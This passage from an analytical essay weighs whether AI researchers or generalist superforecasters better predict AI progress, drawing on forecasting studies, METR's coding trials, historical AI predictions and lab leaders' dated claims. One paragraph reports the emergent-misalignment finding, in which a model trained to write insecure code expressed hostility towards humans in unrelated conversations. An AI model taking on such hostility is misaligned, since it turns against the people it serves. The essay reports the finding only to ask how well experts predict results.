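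The majority vote was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), about as many as expected from coin flips. Taking the best researcher on each topic raised this to 60%, but that isn't evidence of skill, because the luckiest of five people flipping coins for nine pairs would get about 69% on average. The researchers agreed with their majority 75% of the time on average, which is little evidence of shared expertise, since five coin-flippers would agree with their own majority 69% of the time.

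Researchers may still have some skill despite this result. A group with a true accuracy of 60% would get 22 or fewer of 45 pairs right about one time in twelve. Wen and colleagues also chose a challenging set of pairs, and researchers would spend more than nine minutes with a summary before committing months of work to an idea.

But the regularities were there to find. Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search for related papers. It then got 64.4% of the researchers' 45 pairs right and 77% of a full test set of 1,585. Without the training, it did no better than chance. No researcher ever sees 6,000 such comparisons with clear answers, so lack of practice could explain much of the difference. (*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar method to much smaller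 models, using results from public leaderboards.)

Kahneman and Klein would expect a trained system to outperform human experts at a task like this. When cues are weak, statistical methods are better than people at finding them and apply them more consistently. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which statistical predictions beat professionals in 63 cases, tied in 65 and lost in eight.

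Researchers look more skilled when they can learn from results as they go. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), 24 human experts tried to solve machine learning problems by designing a series of experiments for an AI system to run. The best human attempt on each problem needed about 7% of the computing that OpenAI's o1 model used to reach the same score. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that, so they were less likely to be misled by luck. Claude Opus 5.5 has since matched the human experts with less than half the computing. Jaffe and Sherburn designed their problems to give quick feedback with little noise, so the experts had an unusually kind environment.

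People also did fairly well in a study of larger advances. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave participants evidence that predated 100 events in AI research. They were right 73% of the time about whether an advance would happen and 67% about which of four approaches would achieve it. However, the events had already happened, and although participants were told to skip any they recognised, half-remembered news could still have helped them.

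Intuition should be least reliable when an experiment resembles nothing the researcher has seen. One team found that training a model to write insecure code could make it express hostility towards humans in unrelated conversations. Before announcing this, the team surveyed experts to see whether they could predict it. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told 80,000 Hours that the people surveyed hadn't expected the result, and *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by another team, calls it "highly unexpected". Researchers are more likely to publicise a survey like this when the result is surprising, so one example can't show how often experts' intuition fails.

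Experts may also disagree so widely that most of them must be missing something. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), twelve coauthors who work on AI research, evaluation and policy estimated the chance that an AI agent would write a paper that met a set standard of review. Two said 10% or less, nine gave figures between 20% and 60%, and one said 95%. They all knew how the agent worked, but not which research questions it would get. An outsider who deferred to one of them could have ended up with almost any forecast.

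### The forecasts in METR's coding trial

Machine learning experts also misjudged how AI tools would affect programmers' work. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks they had chosen from software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Before the results came out, 54 machine learning experts and 34 economists forecast the effect. METR described the trial to them in detail and paid them more for closer forecasts.

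| Group | Expected effect of AI on the time tasks took |
|---|---|
| Economists | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts | 38% less |
| The programmers, beforehand | 24% less |
| The programmers, looking back | 20% less |
| Actual result | 19% more |

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) gives a range of evidence that AI slowed programmers down, including that they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The machine learning experts, who included staff of leading labs and academics from top universities, had on average forecast a speedup, of almost the same size as the economists forecast. Knowing how the models worked didn't help here, perhaps because the result depended just as much on how experienced programmers work in large, old projects.

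The programmers knew those projects, and they were wrong too. Even after the trial, they thought AI had made them faster. But they were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times. Programmers constantly finish tasks and see how long each one takes, but they never see how long the same task takes both with and without AI, so nothing corrects a mistaken belief about the difference.

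The tools have improved since then. METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, with 57 programmers. Programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back certain tasks. METR thinks the real speedup was probably larger. The experts who said 38% may therefore have been right about where the tools were heading, but the question was about the tools of early 2025.

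In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR suspects its staff remembered how wrong people's impressions had been in the first trial. If so, one clear piece of feedback made them more cautious, though nobody knows whether their lower estimates are more accurate.

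### Calculating instead of guessing

A researcher could reply that none of this matters much for AI forecasts, because researchers can calculate from scaling laws and trend data instead of relying on intuition. Wu and colleagues mention scaling relationships in deep learning and Moore's law in computer chips as cases where past observations have given people useful expectations about the future.

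Kahneman would agree that calculation is better than intuition. In his first study with Amos Tversky, they asked statisticians, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, to choose sample sizes for experiments by intuition. The statisticians chose badly despite knowing the relevant rules, so Kahneman and Tversky advised researchers to compute sample sizes instead. This suggests that knowing about scaling laws helps an AI forecaster only if the forecaster uses them to calculate.

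But Kahneman and Klein say that a formula also needs certain conditions: the right variables, an outcome people can measure reliably, a body of similar cases, and circumstances unlikely to change and make it obsolete. Scaling laws come close to meeting these conditions when a developer uses them to predict how a somewhat larger version of an existing model will perform. Forecasts of next year's benchmark scores meet most of them, but the circumstances can change without warning.

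In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn measured how efficiently models used computing compared with the best human experts. The best models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled every three months since. The older trend implies 1.8-fold growth in a year and the newer one 16-fold, so a researcher who carefully fitted the data in November 2025 would have badly underestimated the growth in 2026. Yet the final scores in the same experiments doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Someone forecasting "research ability" has to decide which of these measures matters, and can't do so from the data alone.

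For AGI, forecasters don't agree on the variables or on how to recognise the outcome, and there are no similar cases. They can still calculate a date, but only by making assumptions. Jaffe and Sherburn put their new doubling time into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, because it assumes that efficiency grows as fast in the labs' largest projects as on small problems with quick, clean feedback. A machine learning researcher may be able to judge better than most people whether that is true, but has had no practice at turning such judgments into AGI dates.

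Researchers also have less of an advantage when a forecast is calculated from trends, since a superforecaster can look up the same trends. Researchers can still give reasons for choosing one trend over another or for expecting a trend to break, and others can examine those reasons.

### Superforecasters and decade-long questions

Superforecasters meet both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions on the kind of questions they became known for. They answered hundreds of these questions and learned the results within months. They also stayed accurate from one year to the next, which couldn't have happened if the events had been unpredictable.

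None of this holds for questions that run for decades. Kahneman and Klein grouped long-term political forecasting with stock picking, as tasks with almost no regularities to learn. They relied on a study by Tetlock in which experts predicted distant political events no better than ordinary newspaper readers. AI may be more predictable than politics, since computing and investment have followed fairly steady trends. But a superforecaster who started in 2011 could have seen the outcome of at most one round of ten-year forecasts, and the XPT's forecasts for 2050 can't be checked for more than twenty years. A good record on short questions could make superforecasters overconfident about AGI, just as successful experiments could make researchers overconfident.

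Superforecasters rely on intuition less than most experts do. They look up how often similar events have happened, write down their reasons and revise their estimates. These habits should help with forecasts over any period, but there is little evidence of how much they help over decades. Choosing which past events resemble AGI also takes judgement, and superforecasters have had no more feedback on such choices than researchers have.

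An experienced person's confidence in an AGI date adds little reason to believe it, whether that person trains models or wins forecasting tournaments. It is more useful when a researcher explains why training data will or won't run short, or a superforecaster gives evidence about how long earlier technologies took to spread, because other people can check the explanation and the evidence.

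## Does closeness to AI research breed overconfidence?

The counter-charge is that closeness to AI research leads people to overestimate its speed. Critics usually call this overconfidence, a word that covers three separate faults: giving ranges that are too narrow, giving dates that are too early, and being too sure of one theory about how AI will develop.

### Narrow ranges, early dates and one theory

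Suppose Ana and Ben each forecast when ten milestones will arrive, giving a range for each that they are 80% sure contains the true date. Only four of Ana's ranges contain the true date. Three milestones arrive before her range begins and three after it ends, so her ranges are much too narrow, but she doesn't lean towards early dates. Eight of Ben's ranges contain the true date, as they should, but nine of the ten milestones arrive later than his central estimate, so he is too optimistic even though he judges his own uncertainty well.

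Being too sure of a theory can move a forecast date earlier or later. Cara gives AGI an 80% chance by 2035 if larger versions of today's models are enough, and 10% if AGI needs a new idea. If she thinks the two theories are equally likely, her overall probability is 45%. If she is 95% sure that larger models are enough, it rises to 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 10% = 76.5%. If she is 95% sure that AGI needs a new idea, it falls to 13.5%. Her range of dates can stay wide in both cases, since someone sure that larger models are enough may have little idea how much larger they need to be.

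The AI experts in the XPT gave earlier dates than the superforecasters without being clearly surer of them. For a single system that passes a long Turing test and three other tests, Hadshar gives a 90% range of 2029 to 2100 for the nine AI experts and 2035 to 2120 for the superforecasters. The experts' range is 14 years narrower, but people can usually be more exact about nearer events. Measured proportionally from 2022, the experts' range is wider, because its late end is 11 times as far away as its early end, compared with 7.5 times for the superforecasters.

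Shane Legg's forecasts show how much a range can depend on how a person expresses it. Around 2011, soon after he co-founded DeepMind, Legg gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. At the end of 2011, he described his belief as a log-normal curve with its peak at 2025, its mean at 2028 and a long tail of later dates. If the curve starts at the end of 2011, its 10% and 90% points fall at about 2021 and 2036. Those dates are about 15 years apart, compared with 32 years in the other forecast, though the central date is almost the same.

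### Why insiders might be too bold

Kahneman and Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average, or 49 if everything went as badly as possible, but they took about 56. The students had taken the inside view, working forward through the steps of their own thesis instead of asking how long such work usually takes. People predicting someone else's task were less optimistic.

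An AI researcher who predicts when AGI will arrive may be forecasting the success of their own project, and so may commit the planning fallacy. But most AI researchers aren't trying to build AGI, and they see most of the field's work from outside. The planning fallacy should therefore bias forecasts most when a company predicts what its own models will do.

Another possible cause is that the field attracts optimists. The best-known study of AI dates, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), collected 95 predictions and reported that those of experts and non-experts were indistinguishable, with both groups most often putting AI 15 to 25 years away. But AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that this finding came from misreading a spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not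 whether an expert had made it. As a result, Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and three others were on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them:

| Who made the prediction | AI 10–25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
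| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers gave the earliest dates. Either the planning fallacy or selection could explain this, since someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to work on it. Other AI researchers chose the 10–25 year window much less often than futurists did, so technical knowledge alone doesn't seem to make people expect AI soon. Each group is small, and the collection includes only predictions that somebody thought worth publishing.

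AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* repeats the mistaken finding but also gives better reasons to distrust predicted dates for AI. Individual predictions differ by about a century, so many must be wrong. Old and recent predictions also have a fairly similar spread, which suggests new evidence has not affected them much.

Financial and career incentives could also lead researchers to forecast earlier dates. This is hard to test, because the people with the strongest incentives also have the best information. Legg's case is some evidence against such an effect. He has kept the same date since at least 2011, even though his incentives changed a great deal as DeepMind grew from a small start-up into a large part of Google.

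There is little direct evidence on whether colleagues in a lab talk one another into early dates, but researchers' surroundings do seem to affect their forecasts. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outdo people at every task by a date 11 years earlier than the others expected. The groups' knowledge of machine learning probably doesn't differ enough to explain this. On the other hand, most researchers don't assume their colleagues agree with them. When asked how much their view of this date differed from the typical AI researcher's, 46% said a moderate amount and 10% said a lot.

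### Forecasts of distant risks

The XPT's organisers found stronger signs of insularity among the participants most worried about AI. In the 2025 journal version of their results, Karger and colleagues report that this group made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. The group also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

Karger and colleagues suggest that people search for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when an outcome is less likely to embarrass them. On this account, the worried participants kept their short-range forecasts reasonable because they expected to be scored on them, but had no similar restraint on their forecasts about 2100.

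But a careful forecaster with consistent views could produce the same contrast. Suppose a worried participant gives AGI a 5% chance by 2030 and an 80% chance by 2100, and thinks it would lead to catastrophe one time in four. The participant's forecast of catastrophe is then 1.25% by 2030 and 20% by 2100. A sceptic who accepts the same AGI dates but thinks catastrophe would follow one time in a hundred gets 0.05% and 0.8%. Their forecasts differ by about one percentage point for 2030 and 19 for 2100, although they disagree by the same amount about how dangerous AGI would be.

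The mistaken guesses about other people are harder to explain in this way. Participants had four months to read one another's arguments, and the tournament paid them for predicting others' answers to the long-run questions. Some may have expected the sceptics to change their minds. More likely, they were used to being around people who shared their worries, which would support the idea that social agreement leads to overconfidence. But the evidence is about people who fear AI, many of whom had never built any, and it concerns how dangerous AI will be, not when AGI will arrive.

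### From Dartmouth to radiology

AI researchers have made bold forecasts since the field began. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the 1956 Dartmouth conference among its five case studies. The conference's organisers had proposed that ten scientists could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts.

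Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who both attended the 1956 Dartmouth conference on AI, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997, 39 years after their prediction. In 1965, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Two years later, Marvin Minsky, one of the conference's organisers, wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation.

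Few people knew more about AI than these three. Their dates were too early, and Simon and Newell were also very sure of a theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols according to rules. The theory was good enough for chess, where only the date was wrong, since the machine that won in 1997 relied on programmed rules and fast search. But it failed for language, where progress came mainly from systems that learn from data.

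Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists was about medicine as well as AI. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ them. Hinton has since said that he meant only the reading of scans, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. His knowledge of neural networks gave him no special insight into the rest of radiologists' work, which includes carrying out procedures and advising other doctors, or into the regulation and legal liability that hospitals have to consider.

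These forecasts can't show how often experts are too bold, because people remember them for being wrong. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* describes a 2006 vote at Dartmouth in which about 40% of participants said machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and about as many said machines never would. Hardly anyone quotes those answers, which may prove too cautious.

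### Fixed lists of milestones

A survey with a fixed list of milestones gives a fairer picture because every item can be scored. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked all 32 narrow tasks in a survey of machine learning researchers. The researchers' median answers implied that AI would have achieved about nine of the tasks by early 2023. Levermore judged that it had achieved ten, with a 90% range of 7 to 15 because some were hard to judge.

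The forecasts earned a Brier score of 0.19. Levermore calculated that the score would have worsened to 0.26 or 0.27 if the researchers had expected every task to take either 1.5 times as long or two thirds as long. The researchers were therefore about right on the overall speed.

The researchers were less good at predicting which tasks would come first. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would happen, and gave each task a 31% chance, would have scored 0.21, hardly worse than the researchers did. The researchers did have some idea of the order, because shuffling their dates at random among the tasks gave a worse score of 0.31. But AI progressed faster than they expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

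In later surveys, researchers' forecasts were too cautious. Grace and colleagues compared answers from 2022 and 2023 on the same 32 tasks and found that the expected date had moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11. The expected date for machines outdoing people at every task moved 13 years earlier, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The largest known error was about mathematics. In late 2023, researchers gave AI an even chance of proving theorems worthy of a top journal by 2045 and of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems by 2050, but AI did both in 2026.

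Researchers don't seem to base their AGI dates on such milestones. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers surveyed in 2019 expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034, much earlier than those surveyed in 2016 did. Yet the forecast for human-level machine intelligence moved later, from 2062 to 2076. This would not have happened if closeness to the work made researchers steadily bolder. It also means that a good record on milestones is weak evidence that the same people's AGI dates are accurate.

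### Dated statements from the labs

The forecasts that attract the most attention come from the leaders and staff of the top labs. *2025 in AI predictions* collects notable statements by insiders and outsiders and scores twelve about 2025. Nine were too bold, one was too cautious, one was partly right, and the only fully correct one came from Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype.

The compiler warns of a selection effect, since people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from AI. Some of the misses were also fairly small. One person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and OpenAI's AI solved one about nine months after the year ended.

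Complete records look less one-sided. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has graded all 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025, and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. These totals can't show whether the forecasts were overconfident, because being right about half the time is well calibrated for someone who was 50% sure but overconfident for someone who was 90% sure. Cotra answered a fixed list of questions about 2025 and reported on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on AI companies' revenue.

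Amodei's forecast about code drew attention because people expected it to fail. In March 2025, he said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all code. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) describes putting the forecast in a calendar, expecting to laugh at it a year later.

The six months ended in September 2025. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published the following month, applied the forecast only to Anthropic, the reading most favorable to Amodei. It estimated that AI was writing about half of the code that staff merged into the company's shared codebase. The share was around 90% on a minority of teams, and it might have been nearly that high overall if throwaway scripts were included. The forecast looked much worse for professional software in general.

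Redwood Research thought that AI would be writing 90% of Anthropic's merged code after 9 to 15 months, two to three times as long as the middle of Amodei's range. The Redwood writer, who had expected Amodei's forecast to fail, claimed an advantage over him of a little more than one bit, meaning that the writer had given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability that Amodei had.

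The share of code written by AI kept rising. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding product, put it at "pretty much 100%" across the company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a lower figure for May 2026, more than 80% of merged code, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic considers the 80% conservative, partly because the remaining code includes files that other software generated. Daring Fireball's writer had expected to laugh at Amodei's claim, but concluded that it was wrong mainly because it was too simple.

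Amodei was too early, but people who expected little change were further off. If the share in October 2025 was 50%, his forecast of 90% was 40 points too high, and a forecast that it would stay in the low single digits would have been more than 45 points too low.

Amodei's later statements are better evidence about incentives than the forecast itself. In October 2025, he said that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but when the interviewer asked whether he meant all the company's code, he answered "on many teams". An Anthropic employee had also told a conference that the figure was 90%, which Redwood Research considers false. Redwood Research notes that Amodei benefits if people believe that he was right and that AI is progressing fast. Yet Anthropic itself later published the lower figure, and warned in the same document that its research staff had probably overestimated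 when they reported producing about four times as much with AI.

OpenAI's research intern is a useful test because the company announced a deadline before anyone knew the outcome. In October 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI was on course to build an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). In *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026, OpenAI said it had reached this goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

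By that definition, an intern can need help, and people had to step in to help OpenAI's at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also chose the goal, the definition and the measurements, and a company can move staff and computing to a project to meet a deadline. Still, the planning fallacy should be strongest when a company forecasts its own project, and this project doesn't seem to have been late.

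A few other insiders' statements in *2025 in AI predictions* had also come due by December 2026, and they don't all err in the same direction:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk of xAI, 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Too bold |
| Julian Schrittwieser of Anthropic, 2025 | Models will work alone for full eight-hour days by mid-2026 | About right at a 50% success rate |
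| OpenAI, November 2025 | AI will make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028 | Much too cautious |

Schrittwieser's forecast did well because time horizons kept growing. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 could manage 12-hour tasks by about March 2026, but the best horizon METR had reported by May at an 80% success rate was only about three hours. *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) gave OpenAI's forecast ten months before the company's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. A company may prefer to sound modest in an official statement, but commercial incentives don't push every forecast from a lab towards excitement.

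Legg's date of 2028 is well known partly because it hasn't failed yet. Moravec, a comparable expert, predicted AGI by 2010, and his prediction gets much less attention now. Legg also predicted in 2011 that within eight years there would be an impressive "proto-AGI", a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple problems. DeepMind's Gato, which handled images, text, video games and a robot arm, came close to this description in 2022, between two and three years late.

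Legg may also have made his 2028 target easier. His 2011 forecast gave that date for human-level AI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, his 50% for 2028 now refers to an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which would include achievements like new scientific theories, three to six years later. If "human-level" meant full AGI in 2011, his date is now a few years later, which would still be a small error for a fifteen-year-old forecast.

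### When experts were too cautious

In 2022 the experts also expected less than happened, both on the benchmarks and on the cost of the largest training run, so closeness to AI did not make them too bold on those questions. Specialists can overestimate progress in their field, as experts did with climate technology, but AI researchers' forecasts about mathematics fell even further short of what happened.

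The reply is weaker against the charge that forecast ranges are too narrow. The XPT's experts gave too little probability to high scores on MATH and MMLU, so they were both overconfident and too cautious. The reply also doesn't cover lab leaders, since few insiders took part in the XPT, and it can't settle whether anyone's AGI date is too early.

A reader can correct for overconfidence by widening a forecast's range without changing its central date, or by moving that date later. The experts' narrow ranges on benchmarks are a good reason to widen AI researchers' ranges. Moving their dates later makes sense only if researchers usually expect progress too soon. Levermore's scores don't support that, and researchers' forecasts since 2022 suggest moving many of their milestones earlier. For lab leaders, Amodei's forecast suggests allowing two or three times as long as they say, but OpenAI's forecast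 about discoveries would have needed to be moved earlier.

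## Generalists and specialists in other fields

The case for trusting superforecasters over AI experts draws on the belief that skilled generalists forecast better than specialists. Much of the evidence people cite for this belief comes from two comparisons of political forecasts: a study Tetlock published in 2005 and a contest with US intelligence analysts in 2013 and 2014. Neither compared superforecasters with specialists in the subject of the questions.

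### Tetlock's study of political experts

For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock collected some 28,000 predictions from about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. He and the journalist Dan Gardner describe the study in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). The experts predicted, for instance, whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same, and whether there would be open war in Korea. According to Collins's *Expert Political judgment*, questions had three possible outcomes, and the experts rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10. Tetlock scored them on calibration and on discrimination, meaning how far they gave higher probabilities to things that happened than to things that didn't.

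The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted things would continue as they were. Formal statistical models were more accurate than all the forecasters.

Tetlock's study mainly compared the experts with other experts, although people often say it showed that they did no better than informed amateurs. Tetlock called the comparison group "dilettantes" and explained only in the last appendix that they had doctorates and were forecasting outside their own area. Gavin Leech, who runs the research consultancy Arb with the forecaster Misha Yagudin, pointed this out in the discussion of their review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). Undergraduates did far worse than either group.

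The study shows that detailed knowledge of one region adds little for people who already know a lot about politics. Gardner and Tetlock think extra knowledge stops improving forecasts at about the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*. The equivalent comparison in AI would be between researchers who build language models and researchers who work on computer vision. A superforecaster who knows no machine learning is in a different position, with much better forecasting habits than the undergraduates but perhaps no more knowledge of the subject they are forecasting.

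The choice of questions also made the experts look worse. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2007) that Tetlock's questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". Tetlock had left out what he called "dumb questions", whose answers experts would find obvious, and had divided the possible answers into sensible categories. Someone guessing at random between higher, lower and unchanged inflation therefore couldn't give an absurd answer such as 4,000%. Caplan accepted that experts are overconfident about controversial questions, but an earlier Econlib post (2005) notes that this doesn't make them overconfident about their field's core findings.

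Tetlock largely agrees that readers took the result too far. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done, and that the 2005 study had no data on whether forecasting is futile beyond five years. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, he called it dangerous to ignore experts completely.

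The study's best-known finding is that accuracy varied with thinking style. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many things. The hedgehogs applied one favourite theory everywhere, often called outcomes certain or impossible, and did worse than random guessing. The foxes drew on several theories, doubted themselves more and did better than random guessing, and some beat the more-of-the-same rule.

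Foxes also learned more from their mistakes. When an expert estimates in advance how likely an event is under each of two rival theories, those estimates imply how much the expert should change their mind if it happens. Collins reports that foxes made about 59% of that change when events surprised them, while hedgehogs made 19%. CXO Advisory, which summarises research for investors, adds that hedgehogs were especially weak at long-range forecasts in their own field, perhaps because knowing more had made them less flexible.

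Whether a forecaster is a hedgehog depends on how they reason, not on whether they are an AI researcher. Someone who is sure that larger models will produce AGI, or that every exciting technology disappoints, is reasoning like a hedgehog. A reader can look for such reasoning in a forecaster's rationale without knowing which group the forecaster belongs to.

### The contest with intelligence analysts

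In November 2013, David Ignatius wrote in the *Washington Post* that the top forecasters in the intelligence agencies' tournament had performed about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepted messages and other secret data. People soon restated this as superforecasters beating the CIA by 30%.

Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for the government, and his colleagues wrote the study usually cited in support. It covered 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of Good Judgment, report that the Good Judgment Project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where analysts used points to trade shares in outcomes. The average Brier scores were about 0.15 for the method and 0.23 for the market. The study can't be the whole basis for Ignatius's figure, because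 fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when his article came out.

The two sides also combined their forecasts in different ways. The project's method, "all surveys logit", used forecasts from ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters. It gave more weight to people with better records, more expertise and better results on psychological tests, then moved the combined probability closer to 0 or 1. The last step makes sense when forecasters have different evidence. If five people have each seen a different clue and each says 70%, the clues together justify a probability above 70%. A simple version squares the odds, so that 7 to 3 becomes 49 to 9, or about 84%. This improves the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.02 if the event happens, but worsens it from 0.49 to 0.71 if it doesn't.

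The analysts' forecasts got no such treatment. Their market gave more influence to whoever felt more confident at the time, and relatively few people traded on it. Leech and Yagudin compared the market with simpler ways of combining the volunteers' forecasts, in their review and in a later article, IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023):

| How the volunteers' forecasts were combined | Accuracy compared with the analysts' market |
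|---|---|
| All surveys logit | 34.7% better |
| A prediction market | About 10% better, not statistically significant |
| A simple average | Notably worse |

Most of the 34.7% may therefore have come from the statistics. Goldstein and colleagues also chose the winning method after seeing the results, although several of the project's other methods were almost as accurate. Nobody knows how well the analysts would have done with the same weighting and adjustment of their forecasts.

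Good Judgment has acknowledged the limits of this comparison. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler write that the company has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. There was also no superforecasters' market to compare with the analysts' market, because the project didn't set one up until the following year. That year, the superforecasters' market and the all surveys logit method showed no statistically significant difference in accuracy. This suggests indirectly that a superforecasters' market would have beaten the analysts too. But the two comparisons used different questions, and finding no significant difference between two methods doesn't prove they are equally good.

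Even a fair contest would have shown little about specialists. In a comment on the review, Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a paper on forecasting in government, wrote that analysts could choose which questions to answer. An expert on the Horn of Africa might have forecast the price of the rouble as a break from normal work.

Analysts also normally present their conclusions in written reports rather than through a market, and it is unclear whether the market was more accurate than those reports. An earlier study asked five outside analysts to make their own forecasts, then read intelligence reports and estimate the probabilities they implied. It found the reports less accurate than the market. Mandel (2019) disputed this conclusion in *Too soon to tell*. According to Leech and Yagudin, he found a correlation of 0.98 between the accuracy of the five readers' own forecasts and the accuracy of the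 forecasts they attributed to the reports. The earlier study may therefore have measured the readers' forecasting ability more than the accuracy of the reports.

Still, volunteers with an internet connection did about as well as professionals with access to secrets, which is impressive. This supports the claim that forecasting skill can make up for a lack of inside information on political questions, but not the claim that such skill is worth 30% more than knowledge of the subject.

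### Leech and Yagudin's review

Leech and Yagudin looked for every study that compared skilled forecasters with experts. They found surprisingly few, and many had serious flaws. Some experts had aims other than accuracy, and some groups were too small to produce a good combined forecast. Only one study, still unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters were about 3% better. Leech and Yagudin were also 99% confident that forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that forecasters beat simple statistical models.

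The review was quick, about two weeks' work for one person. But Yagudin helps lead a forecasting group, so he had no obvious interest in playing down forecasters' advantage. In 2023, he and Leech still suspected that the best forecasters were at least 10% more accurate than experts with no training in probability. That compares the best forecasters with ordinary experts, and they found almost no evidence on how the best experts would do against the best forecasters.

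Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objected that most of the studies didn't include superforecasters. He was right, but that also means those studies can't show that superforecasters beat specialists.

The 95% confidence about simple models may also be too high, since the XPT's forecasters didn't beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. On questions where little changes, a generalist's forecast may be no better than what anybody could get from a chart.

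### Covid-19 and other infectious diseases

The Covid-19 pandemic is a popular example of amateurs outdoing experts. Leech and Yagudin write in their IFP article that one of the earliest warnings came from an anonymous user of Metaculus, when many public health experts were playing down the danger. But with so many users making predictions, somebody was likely to be early. A more informative result is that Metaculus users as a group beat a panel of experts at predicting the number of US cases and deaths by certain dates.

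An epidemiologist knows how a virus spreads through a population that behaves in a given way, but the number of deaths by a given date also depends on when governments close schools and how many people obey. Generalists could also use the epidemiologists' published models, so the result doesn't show how well generalists would have done without experts.

A broader comparison found a much smaller gap. The forecasting company Hypermind tracked experts, experienced forecasters and people who were both across 217 forecasting problems about infectious diseases. The experienced forecasters were 3% better than the average expert. That is the difference between, for example, Brier scores of 0.200 and 0.194, which most users of a forecast would never notice. People who were both did best. All the experts had volunteered to forecast, so they were probably better at it than their colleagues, and the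 gap might have been wider with a random sample of experts.

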